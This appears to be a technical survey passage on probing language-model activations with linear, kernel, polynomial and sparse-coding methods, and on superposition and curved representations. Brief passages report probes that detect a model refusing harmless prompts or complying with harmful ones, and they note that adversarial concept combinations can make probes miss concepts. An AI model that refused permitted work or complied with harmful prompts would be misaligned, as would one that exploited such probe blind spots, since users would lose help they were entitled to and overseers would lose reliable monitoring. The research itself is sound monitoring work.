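Researchers first applied kernels to the study of grammar through the structural probe. Hewitt and Manning trained a matrix B so that the squared distance ‖B(x − y)‖² between two words' vectors, x and y, would match the number of links between the words in the parse tree. Squaring the distance makes an exact match possible. If each link has length 1 and its own perpendicular direction, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef ran", one link joins "the" to "chef" and another joins "chef" to "ran". Placing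 the three words at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) gives squared distances of 1 for each linked pair and 2 between "the" and "ran".

*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves that the distances also uniquely determine the tree, and notes that their rank order is enough to recover it. The tree is the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance.

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, saw no reason why syntax should be available to a linear map in particular. They kept the matrix B but replaced the squared distance D = ‖B(x − y)‖² with the squared distance that an RBF kernel implies,

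2 − 2 exp(−D / 2σ²).

This adds no trained parameters, so probe size does not distort the comparison with the linear probe. They tested it on multilingual BERT in six languages. The table gives the percentage of links that each probe recovered.

| Language | Linear | Polynomial kernel | RBF kernel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basque | 58.4 | 50.1 | 61.0 |
| English | 58.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 57.1 | 63.1 |
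| Korean | 68.6 | 67.6 | 71.9 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 54.4 | 57.0 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 55.3 | 61.7 |

The RBF kernel performed best in every language. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly. They suggested that the RBF kernel does well because it resembles attention, which transformers use to move information between words. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the dot product of two transformed activations, and so is the RBF kernel if the transformed activations all have the same length.

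The results don't support the conclusion about non-linear encoding. The new distance increases whenever D increases, so for any given B both formulas rank the pairs of words in the same order, and the tree depends only on that order. Using the RBF probe's learned B in the linear probe would therefore produce exactly the same trees. This means a linear map that recovers 62.8% of the English links exists, but training with the linear formula didn't find it.

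The kernel changes the training. The new distance can never exceed 2, so it barely distinguishes between pairs of words that are far apart, and the fit concentrates on close pairs. White and colleagues use this to explain why the RBF probe ordered the full set of distances less accurately than the linear probe did in English, Finnish and Korean. The experiment is good evidence that a different training objective finds more of the links, but not that the syntax lies on a curved surface.

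*Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (Pal and Pawar, 2024) simplified the design and again found that the RBF version worked better on BERT than the linear one. Neither version recovers the full parse. Squared distances were not designed to represent the type and direction of each link, as *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out. A distance is the same both ways, so it can't show which of two words depends on the other.

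### Small neural networks as a check

A small neural network is a useful probe when nobody knows what shape the representation takes. It decoded "country" in BlueDot's puzzle network, where a linear probe failed, but it failed on the onion codes in small recurrent networks.

For many concepts, a more flexible probe adds almost nothing over a linear one. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) compared linear probes with small neural networks at identifying the language of a text in six multilingual models. The average difference was less than one percentage point, and accuracy was above 90% at every layer after the initial embedding. When the gain is this small on a concept that is easy to decode, there is little reason to look for a curved boundary.

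### An argument for polynomials

Lee and Kondor argue that the choice of probe should follow from general principles, and that two reasonable requirements leave only polynomials.

The first requirement is stability under changes of coordinates. Two language models can give the same score to every possible next token on every input and still have different activations. For example, one model could store a coordinate at twice the size and halve the output-layer weights applied to it. Since the models behave identically, if a type of probe can read a concept in one, the same type of probe should be able to read it in the other.

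Lee and Kondor prove that the final-layer activations of two such models are related by an invertible affine map. Let x and x* be the two models' activations for the same input, and let Λ and Λ* be the matrices that turn them into scores. Equal scores mean that

Λ*x* = Λx.

If the columns of Λ* are linearly independent, only one x* can produce any given list of scores, and that x* is a linear function of x. The map from x to x* is invertible if the columns of Λ are also linearly independent and the activations span all the dimensions. If the output layer can add constants, the map can also include a shift, which makes it affine.

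Real models never match exactly, so Lee and Kondor also prove that if the scores nearly agree, the activations are nearly aligned. This guarantee is weak when some directions in activation space barely affect the scores. They tested the idea by moving linear probes from Qwen 2.5 7B to Mistral 7B, using a linear map fitted to unlabelled texts. The transferred probes had AUCs of 0.972 for sentiment and 0.926 for toxicity, but only 0.669 for jailbreaking. A linear map therefore captures much but not all of the relationship between these two models.

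The second requirement is that the probe be shallow, so that its success reflects the representation and not the probe's capacity to learn. Lee and Kondor call a family of probes shallow if its scores form a finite-dimensional linear space, so every score is a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite list.

They prove that, apart from the family containing only the zero score, the only families of continuous scores that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the degree-1 family and full quadratic probes are the degree-2 family. A family can't contain only some of the quadratic terms. If it contains x², it must also contain the shifted version (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1, and combining a few such shifts gives x and the constant 1. With two coordinates, rotating x₁² produces an x₁x₂ term. A continuous function that isn't a polynomial would need an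 infinite list. For example, shifting eˣ only multiplies it by a constant, but stretching it produces e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, and no finite list of functions can generate them all.

The two requirements rule out different probes. An RBF kernel with a fixed width fails the first, because stretching one coordinate changes which activations are close together. Crabbé and van der Schaar proved that their explanations stay the same under maps that preserve distances, such as rotations. Neural networks of a fixed size meet the first requirement, because the first layer's weights can absorb any affine map. They fail the second, because the sum of two networks with 100 hidden units generally needs 200. If a researcher limits a probe's capacity in some other way, this theorem gives no reason to avoid neural networks.

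There may be practical reasons to choose a quadratic probe over a neural network. Lee and Kondor took a 29-dimensional version of the activations in Pythia-70m, applied 20 random affine maps, and retrained several probes after each one. The full quadratic probe had an average AUC of 0.985, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across the maps. A neural network with a similar number of parameters averaged 0.848, with a standard deviation of 0.188. The network could in principle represent the same scores every time, so the instability must come from training.

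Lee and Kondor acknowledge that their proof covers only the final layer. Middle layers may obey weaker, richer or only approximate symmetries, which could allow richer families of probes. This limit is serious because researchers mostly probe middle layers. Most of Lee and Kondor's own experiments do too, so their support for those results is experimental only.

### How high must the degree be?

Some concepts can only be decoded by a probe of at least a certain degree. XOR, as described earlier, needs degree 2. Lee and Kondor extended this to higher degrees by placing 2N points evenly around a circle with alternating labels. For every N from 2 to 8, a probe of degree N − 1 stayed at about 50% accuracy, while one of degree N reached 98.5% to 99.5% on new points.

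A polynomial of degree N − 1 changes sign at most 2N − 2 times around a circle, but the labels change 2N times, so no such polynomial classifies every point correctly. Some polynomial of that degree does classify all but one correctly, which is 15 out of 16 when N = 8. But the two classes have the same average for every term up to degree N − 1, so by the theorem about equal means, the best fit under a convex loss is a constant, which does no better than chance.

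They found the same pattern in Pythia models that read sentences stating whether each of A, B and C was true. Linear probes recovered the three truth values perfectly, and polynomials then combined the probes' scores to predict whether an odd number of the three were true. At every layer tested, polynomials of degree 1 had an AUC below 0.5, those of degree 2 reached at most 0.68, and those of degree 3 reached at least 0.999. The polynomials received only the three scores, so these results show what degree is needed to combine them. The model may also store the answer along a separate direction.

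For ordinary grammatical concepts, such as whether a word is both a plural noun and an object, moving from degree 1 to degree 2 raised AUC by 0.2 to 2.0 points, and moving to degree 3 added at most another 0.1.

### Probes built from a few products

A full quadratic probe has too many weights for large activations. Lee and Kondor therefore favour a *low-rank product probe*, whose score is a sum of R terms of the form

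α (u·x + a)(v·x + c),

plus an ordinary linear score w·x + b. The number of products, R, is the probe's rank. One product is enough for XOR:

(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)

The score (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) is ¼ at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and −¼ at the other two corners. Suppose another model stores the sum p = x₁ + x₂ and the difference q = x₁ − x₂ instead. The score is then ¼(p − q − 1)(p + q − 1), which is still one product of two weighted sums, but multiplying it out gives terms in p² and q² instead of x₁x₂. A change of coordinates therefore doesn't affect a limit on the number of products, but it does affect a limit on which squares and pairwise products the probe may use.

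Rank 1 is usually too low for concepts stored as distance from a centre. Each product adds at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue to the quadratic part of the score, and a ball in k dimensions needs k eigenvalues of the same sign. A rank-1 probe can therefore represent the slab that captured most of the country information in BlueDot's network, but the full ellipse requires rank 2.

Lee and Kondor's main test was subject-verb agreement, which has the same form as XOR. They applied 30 linear probes to each of the two words and fitted further probes to the resulting 60 scores. The table gives AUCs for three sizes of Pythia.

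| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 million parameters | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The rank-1 probe beat the linear probe by 16.8 to 20.0 points. It also beat the full quadratic probe, although the quadratic probe can represent every score the rank-1 probe can. The quadratic probe overfitted. It had 1,830 squares and products to weight and 4,000 training pairs, and its AUC on the training data was at least 0.995. The rank-1 probe's AUC was at most 0.03 lower on new data than on training data.

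This experiment compares probes and is not evidence about how language models represent agreement. Lee and Kondor paired each subject with a verb from a different sentence to remove clues about the sentence, so the model never processed the two words together.

A second test, on safety, was to detect two kinds of mistake by Qwen 2.5 7B, complying with a harmful prompt and refusing a harmless one. A mistake is the XOR of whether the prompt is harmful and whether the model refuses, and linear probes detected each of these properties almost perfectly. Given the two probes' scores as input, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.906, a full quadratic probe 0.974 and a rank-1 product 0.976. The linear probe's AUC would be about 0.5 if all four combinations were equally common, so one kind of mistake was probably much rarer than the other.

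A linear probe can also do well on a product when the product rises with both factors, as the area of a rectangle does with width and height. In a simulation with area as the target, a linear probe explained 85% of the variance. A rank-1 probe explained 98.4% with 196 weights, and a full quadratic probe explained all of it with 2,145. The rank-1 probe should have been able to match the quadratic probe exactly, so the shortfall probably comes from the fitting. Fitting products is not a convex problem, unlike logistic regression, and Lee and Kondor fitted their classification probes from 30 to 50 random starts and kept the best.

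### Choosing a probe

A sensible way to start is to fit a linear probe and a small neural network probe to the same activations. If the linear probe does well and the neural network does no better on held-out inputs, the linear probe is enough. If the neural network is clearly better, the next step is to find out what shape it has learned, which is hard to tell from its weights. A quadratic probe in a few dimensions is a good first test. In BlueDot's network, a quadratic probe did almost as well as a small neural network probe, so an ellipse or a slab accounts for nearly all of what the neural network probe found. If a quadratic probe falls well short but a probe with an RBF kernel does well, scattered clusters are a more likely explanation.

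The number of labeled examples limits the options. With a few hundred labels and thousands of coordinates, fitting a full quadratic probe or a pair of covariance matrices is unrealistic without heavy shrinkage or a smaller subspace. Including ‖x‖² in a linear probe adds one weight, and each low-rank product adds about 8,200 at 4,096 coordinates.

If a probe has to run on every token, the amount of computation also matters. On a representation with 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe needs about 4,100 multiplications and a rank-1 product about 12,300. A neural network with 100 hidden units needs about 410,000, and an RBF kernel that keeps 1,000 examples needs about 4.1 million.

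Trying many probes also makes a lucky result more likely. With 100 test examples and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the best of six equally good probes can easily appear a few points better than the linear one. Choosing the probe on one set of held-out examples and reporting its accuracy on another avoids this bias.

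## Can a linear probe fail even when every concept is stored as a direction?

Yes, because a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions. The directions of some concepts must then overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. A probe for one concept also responds to other active concepts whose directions overlap with its own, and this unwanted response is called *interference*. A little interference is harmless, but it adds up across active concepts and can make the probe fail.

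If concept j has direction aⱼ and strength zⱼ, the activation f is z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, and a probe with weights bᵢ gives concept i the score

bᵢ·f = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all other concepts j.

In the earlier example, the probe for "cat" was at right angles to the direction for "happy", so "happy" added nothing to the probe's output. In d dimensions, a probe can be at right angles to at most d − 1 independent directions. If a representation stores many more concepts than that, some interference from other concepts is usually unavoidable.

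The smallest case has two concepts and one dimension. Suppose the first concept raises the activation and the second lowers it, so f = z₁ − z₂. If the two are almost never active together, ReLU(f) recovers z₁ and ReLU(−f) recovers z₂ nearly every time. But as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, no linear readout can explain more than half of the variance of each. A linear readout therefore fails to measure the strength of both concepts accurately, though a threshold just above zero still detects whether the first concept is present, except when the second is present too.

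### Three concepts in two dimensions

With three concepts, a linear probe can also fail to tell whether a concept's strength is above a threshold. The following example simplifies one from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). The concepts have directions (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), their strengths are between 0 and 1, and at most two are active at once. The task is to tell whether the first concept's strength is above ½.

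| Strengths (z₁, z₂, z₃) | Activation (x₁, x₂) | z₁ above ½? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.9, 1, 0) | (0.8, 1) | yes |
| (0.9, 0, 1) | (0.8, −1) | yes |
| (0.4, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0) | no |

The flat boundary z₁ = ½ separates these inputs in the space of concept strengths. But in activation space, the third point is halfway between the other two, so no flat boundary can separate it from both.

This happens because the three directions add up to zero, so raising all three strengths equally leaves the activation unchanged. In concept space, the midpoint of the first two inputs is (0.9, 0.5, 0.5), which has the same activation as (0.4, 0, 0). Since at most two concepts are active at once, (0.9, 0.5, 0.5) never occurs and the activation still determines z₁. The correct rule is x₁ + |x₂| > 1, whose boundary has a corner at (1, 0).

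Testing a probe on data like its training data can miss this problem. Suppose the first concept appears in the training data with the second but never with the third. The linear rule x₁ + x₂ > 1 is then right on every training input. On inputs that combine the first and third concepts, the rule outputs yes only if z₁ > ½ + z₃. If strengths are uniformly distributed, it is right on 62.5% of these inputs, compared with 50% for guessing. All of its errors are false negatives, which are worse than false positives if the concept is something dangerous.

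### How many dimensions does linear decoding need?

Suppose a network stores m concepts, of which at most k are active on any input. A non-linear decoder can recover the strength of each concept from an activation with on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. This is a classical result from *compressed sensing*, the study of how to recover a signal with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements. The decoder finds the list of strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists that would produce the activation.

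Garg and colleagues worked out the corresponding number of dimensions for linear decoding. They required every score to be within a tolerance ε of the true strength, for every combination of k concepts with strengths between −1 and 1. They proved that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and that at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary.

To show how many dimensions are enough, they choose the directions at random and use each one both to store its concept and to read it. The overlap between two random directions behaves like the average of d coin flips scored +1 or −1, so its size is usually around 1/√d, and large overlaps are extremely rare. Once d reaches 4 ln m/μ², some choice of directions keeps all the overlaps below μ. If all k active concepts push a probe's score the same way, the total error can approach kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps this error below ε, so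 d = 4k² ln m/ε² dimensions are enough.

The proof that nearly as many are necessary uses an m-by-m table whose entries bᵢ·aⱼ give the response of each probe to each concept.

1. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the table's rank cannot exceed d. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon shows that a low-rank table of this kind must have a large entry off the diagonal.
2. Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every group of about m/4k concepts. If d is too small, each group contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
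3. If every such group contains an interfering pair, there must be many interfering pairs overall (Turán's theorem in graph theory says how many). Some probe therefore suffers this much interference from at least 2k concepts.
4. At least k of those concepts push the score in the same direction. An input with exactly those k concepts produces an error above ε.

Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe does not help, so a single neuron in the next layer has no advantage over a linear probe. Suppose σ(w·x + b), where σ is an increasing function, is above zero exactly when the concept is present. Then w·x must be higher for every input with the concept than for any input without it, so a threshold on w·x would work just as well. Garg and colleagues proved that the same lower bound holds for such yes/no decisions.

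Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare linear and non-linear decoding using an example with a million concepts, 100 of them active. The formula for non-linear decoding gives about 920 dimensions, while the lower bound for linear decoding gives about 20,000. A language model with 4,096 numbers per activation would therefore have enough dimensions for non-linear decoding but too few for linear decoding.

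These figures set the unknown constants in both formulas to one, so they show how the requirements grow, not what a real model needs. In the paper's simulations, the constant for non-linear decoding was about 2, which would raise 920 to about 1,840. The proof of the lower bound also requires m to be at least about 4k³, which is four million concepts here, so it does not strictly cover this example.

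### What if only typical combinations matter?

A network may not need to handle every possible combination. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes one set of k active concepts, draws all the directions at random, and asks how likely linear decoding is to work. The interference terms then have random signs and partly cancel, so their total grows like √k instead of k. Without other noise, every score is within ε of the true strength with probability at least 1 − δ if

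d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

The table compares the formulas for a million concepts, with ε = ½ and δ = 1%. If the error is below ½, a threshold can distinguish a strength of 0 from a strength of 1.

| Type of decoding | Formula | 10 active | 100 active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-linear, every combination (constant set to one) | k ln(m/k) | 115 | 920 |
| Linear, every combination, necessary (constant set to one) | (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) | 500 | 20,000 |
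| Linear, every combination, sufficient | 4k² ln m/ε² | 22,100 | 2,210,000 |
| Linear, one fixed combination, sufficient | (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ) | 1,530 | 15,300 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because both have explicit constants and use the same tolerance. With 100 active concepts, dropping the requirement to cover every combination reduces the number of dimensions needed by a factor of about 145, from 2.2 million to 15,300. The larger figure is useless in practice, since a million dimensions would be enough to give each concept a direction at right angles to all the others. But even 15,300 is well above the 4,096 dimensions of a model that, by Vompa's formula, could have only 26 concepts active at once.

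The formula requires all million scores to be accurate at once, whereas a researcher usually fits one probe. With random directions, 4,096 dimensions and 100 active concepts of strength 1, the interference in a score has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. A probe for an absent concept then crosses a threshold of ½ about 0.07% of the time. Its AUC is above 0.99999, so interference would be almost invisible in an ordinary test. But across a million probes, that error rate produces about 690 false alarms per input, when only 100 concepts are present. Interference also affects a single probe more if its concept is weak. If the concept has a strength of only 0.2 while the others have a strength of 1, the AUC falls to about 0.82.

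Garg and colleagues' result does not conflict with Vompa's. Garg and colleagues consider the worst-case combination and let the designer choose both the storage directions and the probes. Vompa assumes random directions that are independent of the concepts' strengths, and allows probes to fail on some combinations. Which result is more relevant depends on whether someone, such as an attacker, might look for the combinations that make probes fail.

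### Real directions are not random

In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) measured the overlaps between token embeddings in dozens of open language models, and the results give one reason to doubt that concept directions are random. Guha used the mean overlap plus two standard deviations to estimate how much overlap a model allows between unrelated directions. This estimate was above 0.2 in one group of models and below 0.1 in another, where most were at about 0.09 or less. It would be about 0.03 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. If six active concepts each overlap with a probe by 0.09, all with the same sign, the probe gives a score of 0.54 even when its own concept is absent. However, embeddings are only a stand-in for concept directions, and Guha presents the link as a hypothesis.

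Interference can also help when concepts often occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. When the compression was strong, or the training penalised large weights, the networks gave related words similar directions. "December" in a passage then raised the score for "Christmas", usually correctly. Linear decoding can even be perfect with more concepts than dimensions if the concepts' strengths vary along no more than d independent directions.

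This help depends on the correlations staying the same. In Vompa's example of a text about Christmas in July, the probe loses the contribution it normally gets from "December". A linear probe may therefore look better on ordinary text than it would if concepts were independent, and then do worse on unusual text.

### Recovering the concepts before fitting a probe

A possible remedy is to recover the concept strengths first and fit a linear probe to those. *Sparse coding* does this by searching, for each activation, for a short list of active concepts that reproduces it. It needs a *dictionary*, which is the set of concept directions. Given a dictionary D and an activation x, it chooses the strengths h that minimise

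½‖x − Dh‖² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + …),

where λ sets how strongly to prefer few active concepts.

In the three-concept example, the activation (0.8, 1) could come from (0.9, 1, 0), or from the same strengths with any equal amount added to all three. If strengths can't be negative, (0.9, 1, 0) has the smallest total, so the search finds the right answer (apart from slight shrinkage caused by λ). The threshold z₁ > ½ then works for every combination, including the one missing from the training data.

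Sparse coding takes many steps to find the feature strengths for each activation. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) instead uses a small network, called an encoder, to compute them in one pass. The encoder and the dictionary are trained together to reconstruct activations from a few active features. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu and Issa, 2026) found that SAE features matched better between pretrained models than raw activations did, which is consistent with superposition in real models.

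Vompa argues that standard SAEs face the same limits as linear probes, because they compute each feature with a weighted sum followed by an activation function. In an experiment on Qwen3-4B, Vompa replaced the model's activations with reconstructions from several SAEs. A standard SAE raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100, while an SAE that picked features one at a time, subtracting each before choosing the next, raised it by only 0.041. But another iterative method raised it by 0.132 after 16 steps, so extra steps do not always help.

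### A test on new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared these methods on artificial activations, for which they knew the true concepts. They stored between 50 and 10,000 concepts along random directions in fewer dimensions than concepts, typically with ten active at once. The task was again to detect whether the first concept's strength was above ½. Whenever the first concept was active, the other active concepts came from the first half of the list in training and from the second half in the test.

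They then fitted logistic regression to the raw activations and to the concept strengths that each method recovered. Sparse coding with the true dictionary gave about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, however many concepts there were. Its classifier had been trained on the same misleading combinations, so the change in which concepts appear together can't by itself explain much larger drops in accuracy with the other methods.

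With up to 500 concepts, sparse coding with a learned dictionary reached 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. The gap was wider with 100 concepts in 47 dimensions (88% against 68%). SAE features did no better than raw activations overall, and in that setting they did worse regardless of how much training data the researchers used.

To find out why the SAEs failed, the researchers kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with sparse coding. This made little difference. The correlation between recovered and true strengths generally stayed between 0.15 and 0.4, whereas sparse coding with its own learned dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. The problem was therefore the dictionary, since even a perfect search can't recover concepts from the wrong directions. However, the TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of features, did learn good directions when there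 were only 100 concepts.

With 5,000 concepts, neither approach learned the right dictionary. The cosine similarity between learned and true directions averaged only about 0.2 to 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match, and sparse coding with a learned dictionary fell behind the plain linear probe. The title's advice to stop probing and start coding is therefore premature for language models, which probably store far more than 5,000 concepts.

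### Do sparse autoencoders help on real text?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have rarely helped so far. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on SAE features with probes on raw activations for 113 yes/no tasks, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes beat the best alternative on only 2.2% of the tasks. The alternatives included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

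The researchers also tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods helps when choosing the best method for each task on validation data. SAE probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered average test performance. They brought no average benefit when training examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

They also tended to do worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. The best SAE feature for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on a French translation, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The SAE seems to have learned a direction for "living room in English" rather than separate directions for the phrase's meaning and the language. That would be a dictionary problem of the kind Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe, although a single feature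 is weak evidence.

Better dictionaries may not change the picture much for ordinary classification tasks. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried sparse coding on eight text-classification datasets.

| Model | Raw activations | SAE features | Sparse coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

Sparse coding beat a plain linear probe on both models, but by less than 0.2 percentage points. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. This fits the single-probe calculation above, in which typical interference hardly affects the detection of a strong concept.

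None of the eight datasets withholds known combinations of concepts from training, the condition that produced the largest failures in the artificial experiments. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found no public benchmark that does so for natural text. A researcher with labels for two concepts can still run a small version of the test by leaving one combination out of the training data. For example, the researcher could train a toxicity probe on toxic English, harmless English and harmless French, then test it on toxic French. If the probe fails, a second probe trained on all four combinations would show whether a flat boundary could have worked.

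## Can linear probes read concepts that take many values, such as days, dates and places?

A linear probe can answer many yes/no questions about days, dates and places, but which ones it can answer depends on how the network arranges the values. Activations for the days of the week or the years of a century usually lie along a curve, and activations for places may form a surface. Researchers call such a curve or surface a *representation manifold*. Saturday and Sunday occupy part of the curve for days, and a linear probe can answer "is it the weekend?" only if a hyperplane separates that part from the rest.

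### Which values can a flat boundary cut off?

Suppose a network places the seven days evenly around a circle. A line crosses a circle at most twice, so the days on one side of it always form an unbroken run. Saturday and Sunday form such a run, and so does any single day. Monday, Wednesday and Friday do not, so no linear probe on this plane can pick out exactly those three. (A polynomial probe would need degree 3, as with the alternating labels round a circle described earlier.)

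More dimensions help a linear probe if the points representing the days spread into them. There are 2⁷ = 128 ways to label each of the seven days yes or no. A formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the number of these labelings that a hyperplane can produce, provided that no three points lie on a line, no four lie on a plane, and so on.

| Dimensions that the seven points span | Answers a linear probe can produce, out of 128 |
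| --- | --- |
| 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 44 |
| 3 | 84 |
| 4 | 114 |
| 5 | 126 |
| 6 | 128 |

The 44 in the second row are the 42 runs of one to six days, plus "always yes" and "always no".

A straight line is more restrictive, because a probe can't pick out a middle stretch such as the 1970s. As the body-temperature example showed, bending the line into a parabola, so that a value t lands at (t, t²), removes this limit. A probe can then pick out any range, because the score

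−t² + (a + b)t − ab = (t − a)(b − t)

is a weighted sum of the two coordinates plus a constant, and it is positive exactly when t lies between a and b. Here the network supplies the squared term, so the probe stays linear.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) generalize this argument in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. If the coordinates include t, t² and so on up to tᵖ, a weighted sum can equal any polynomial of degree p in t, so one probe can pick out several separate ranges of t. They suggest this as a reason for a network to bend a curve through more dimensions than seem necessary, since each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs.

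The same reasoning applies to places. On a flat map, a straight line can separate the western United States from the rest, but it can't isolate Kansas, which has other states on every side. If the network bends the map into a bowl, a plane can separate any circular region from the rest, including one around Kansas.

### Do networks curve their representations in this way?

The most detailed evidence comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text of fixed width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains. A linear probe on the activations after the first layer predicted this count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is a perfect prediction. This accuracy alone does not show that the model stores the count along a straight line in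 activation space.

When researchers averaged a model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variance. They also found ten features in a learned dictionary that each responded to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Each feature computes a weighted sum and applies a threshold, as a linear probe does, so it could not single out a middle range if the counts lay on a straight line. The features are therefore direct evidence that the curve makes ranges linearly readable.

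Two dimensions would be enough in principle, but they leave very little room for noise when a concept has many values. On a circle of radius 1 with N evenly spaced values, the best direction for isolating one value gives it a score of 1 and gives its neighbours cos(360°/N). The gap is 0.38 for seven days but only 0.0009 for 150 counts. If the network adds two more circles, which go round two and three times as fast, and keeps the vector's total length at 1, the gap grows to 0.0041. The extra circles also make the similarity between two values fall below zero and then rise again as the values get further apart. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern, which they call ringing, in the average activations and in the probes' weights.

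The curve also helps the model compare the current count with the line width to tell whether a line is nearly full. An attention head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The dot product of the two is then large only near the end of the line. If each count were represented in a single dimension, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and their product would not peak there.

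The final choice between breaking the line and continuing it depends on whether the next word is longer than the space left. The model stores these two lengths in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a hyperplane can separate the two cases. The researchers derived a hyperplane from average activations, and it had an AUC of 0.91 on real text.

Causal interventions supported the six-dimensional description. Deleting the count subspace greatly raised the model's loss when the next token was a line break but had little effect otherwise, and replacing one count with another inside the subspace changed where the model broke the line. The exact shape of the count curve is less certain. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that an ideal helix matched a base model's count curve with an R² of 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150, but only 0.18 for counts up to 300. Deleting the helix's dimensions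 had little effect on line breaking within the shorter range, so the model probably also represents the count in other dimensions.

Arithmetic is a second example. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict the sine and cosine of 2πn/T, where n is the sum of two numbers in the prompt. The probes worked well for periods T of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. With a period of 2, the cosine is 1 for even sums and −1 for odd ones, so a linear probe that predicts the cosine also separates odd sums from even ones. A linear probe couldn't do this if the model represented the sums only as positions along a straight line, because odd and even numbers would alternate along it.

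### Circles of days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asked when a feature with several dimensions is more than a bundle of simpler ones. They call it *irreducible* if no rotation and shift of its axes splits it into either of the following:

- two parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be
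- two parts that are never active together, as the parts of a code with a separate direction for each breed of dog would be.

Points spread around a circle meet the definition. Knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values, so the two are dependent however the axes are rotated. Real data never fit the definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores to measure how closely each candidate fits. The first is the smallest amount of information that one axis gives about the other under any rotation. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around a line.

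To find candidates, the researchers grouped similar dictionary directions from sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. An autoencoder needs many similar directions to cover a circle, so a circle should show up as one group. They then rebuilt the activations from each group alone. In GPT-2, the rebuilt activations placed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around separate circles. Out of 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on the combined scores. Few of the other high-scoring groups had an obvious meaning, and the researchers could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

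Prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" tested whether models use their circular representations of weekdays and months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly.

The interventions required a probe that outputs a position on a circle. Ordinary linear regression on the day's number does badly because the numbers jump from 6 back to 0 between Sunday and Monday. For seven points evenly spaced on a circle, the best linear fit explains 66% of the variance and predicts 2.0 for Monday, whose number is 0, and 0.75 for Tuesday, whose number is 1. A *circular probe* predicts the cosine and sine of the day's angle, each with its own weighted sum. Both predictions are linear, and both are perfect if the points lie on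 an exact circle.

Engels and colleagues moved the activation at the day's token to another day's position on the circle and replaced the part of the activation outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

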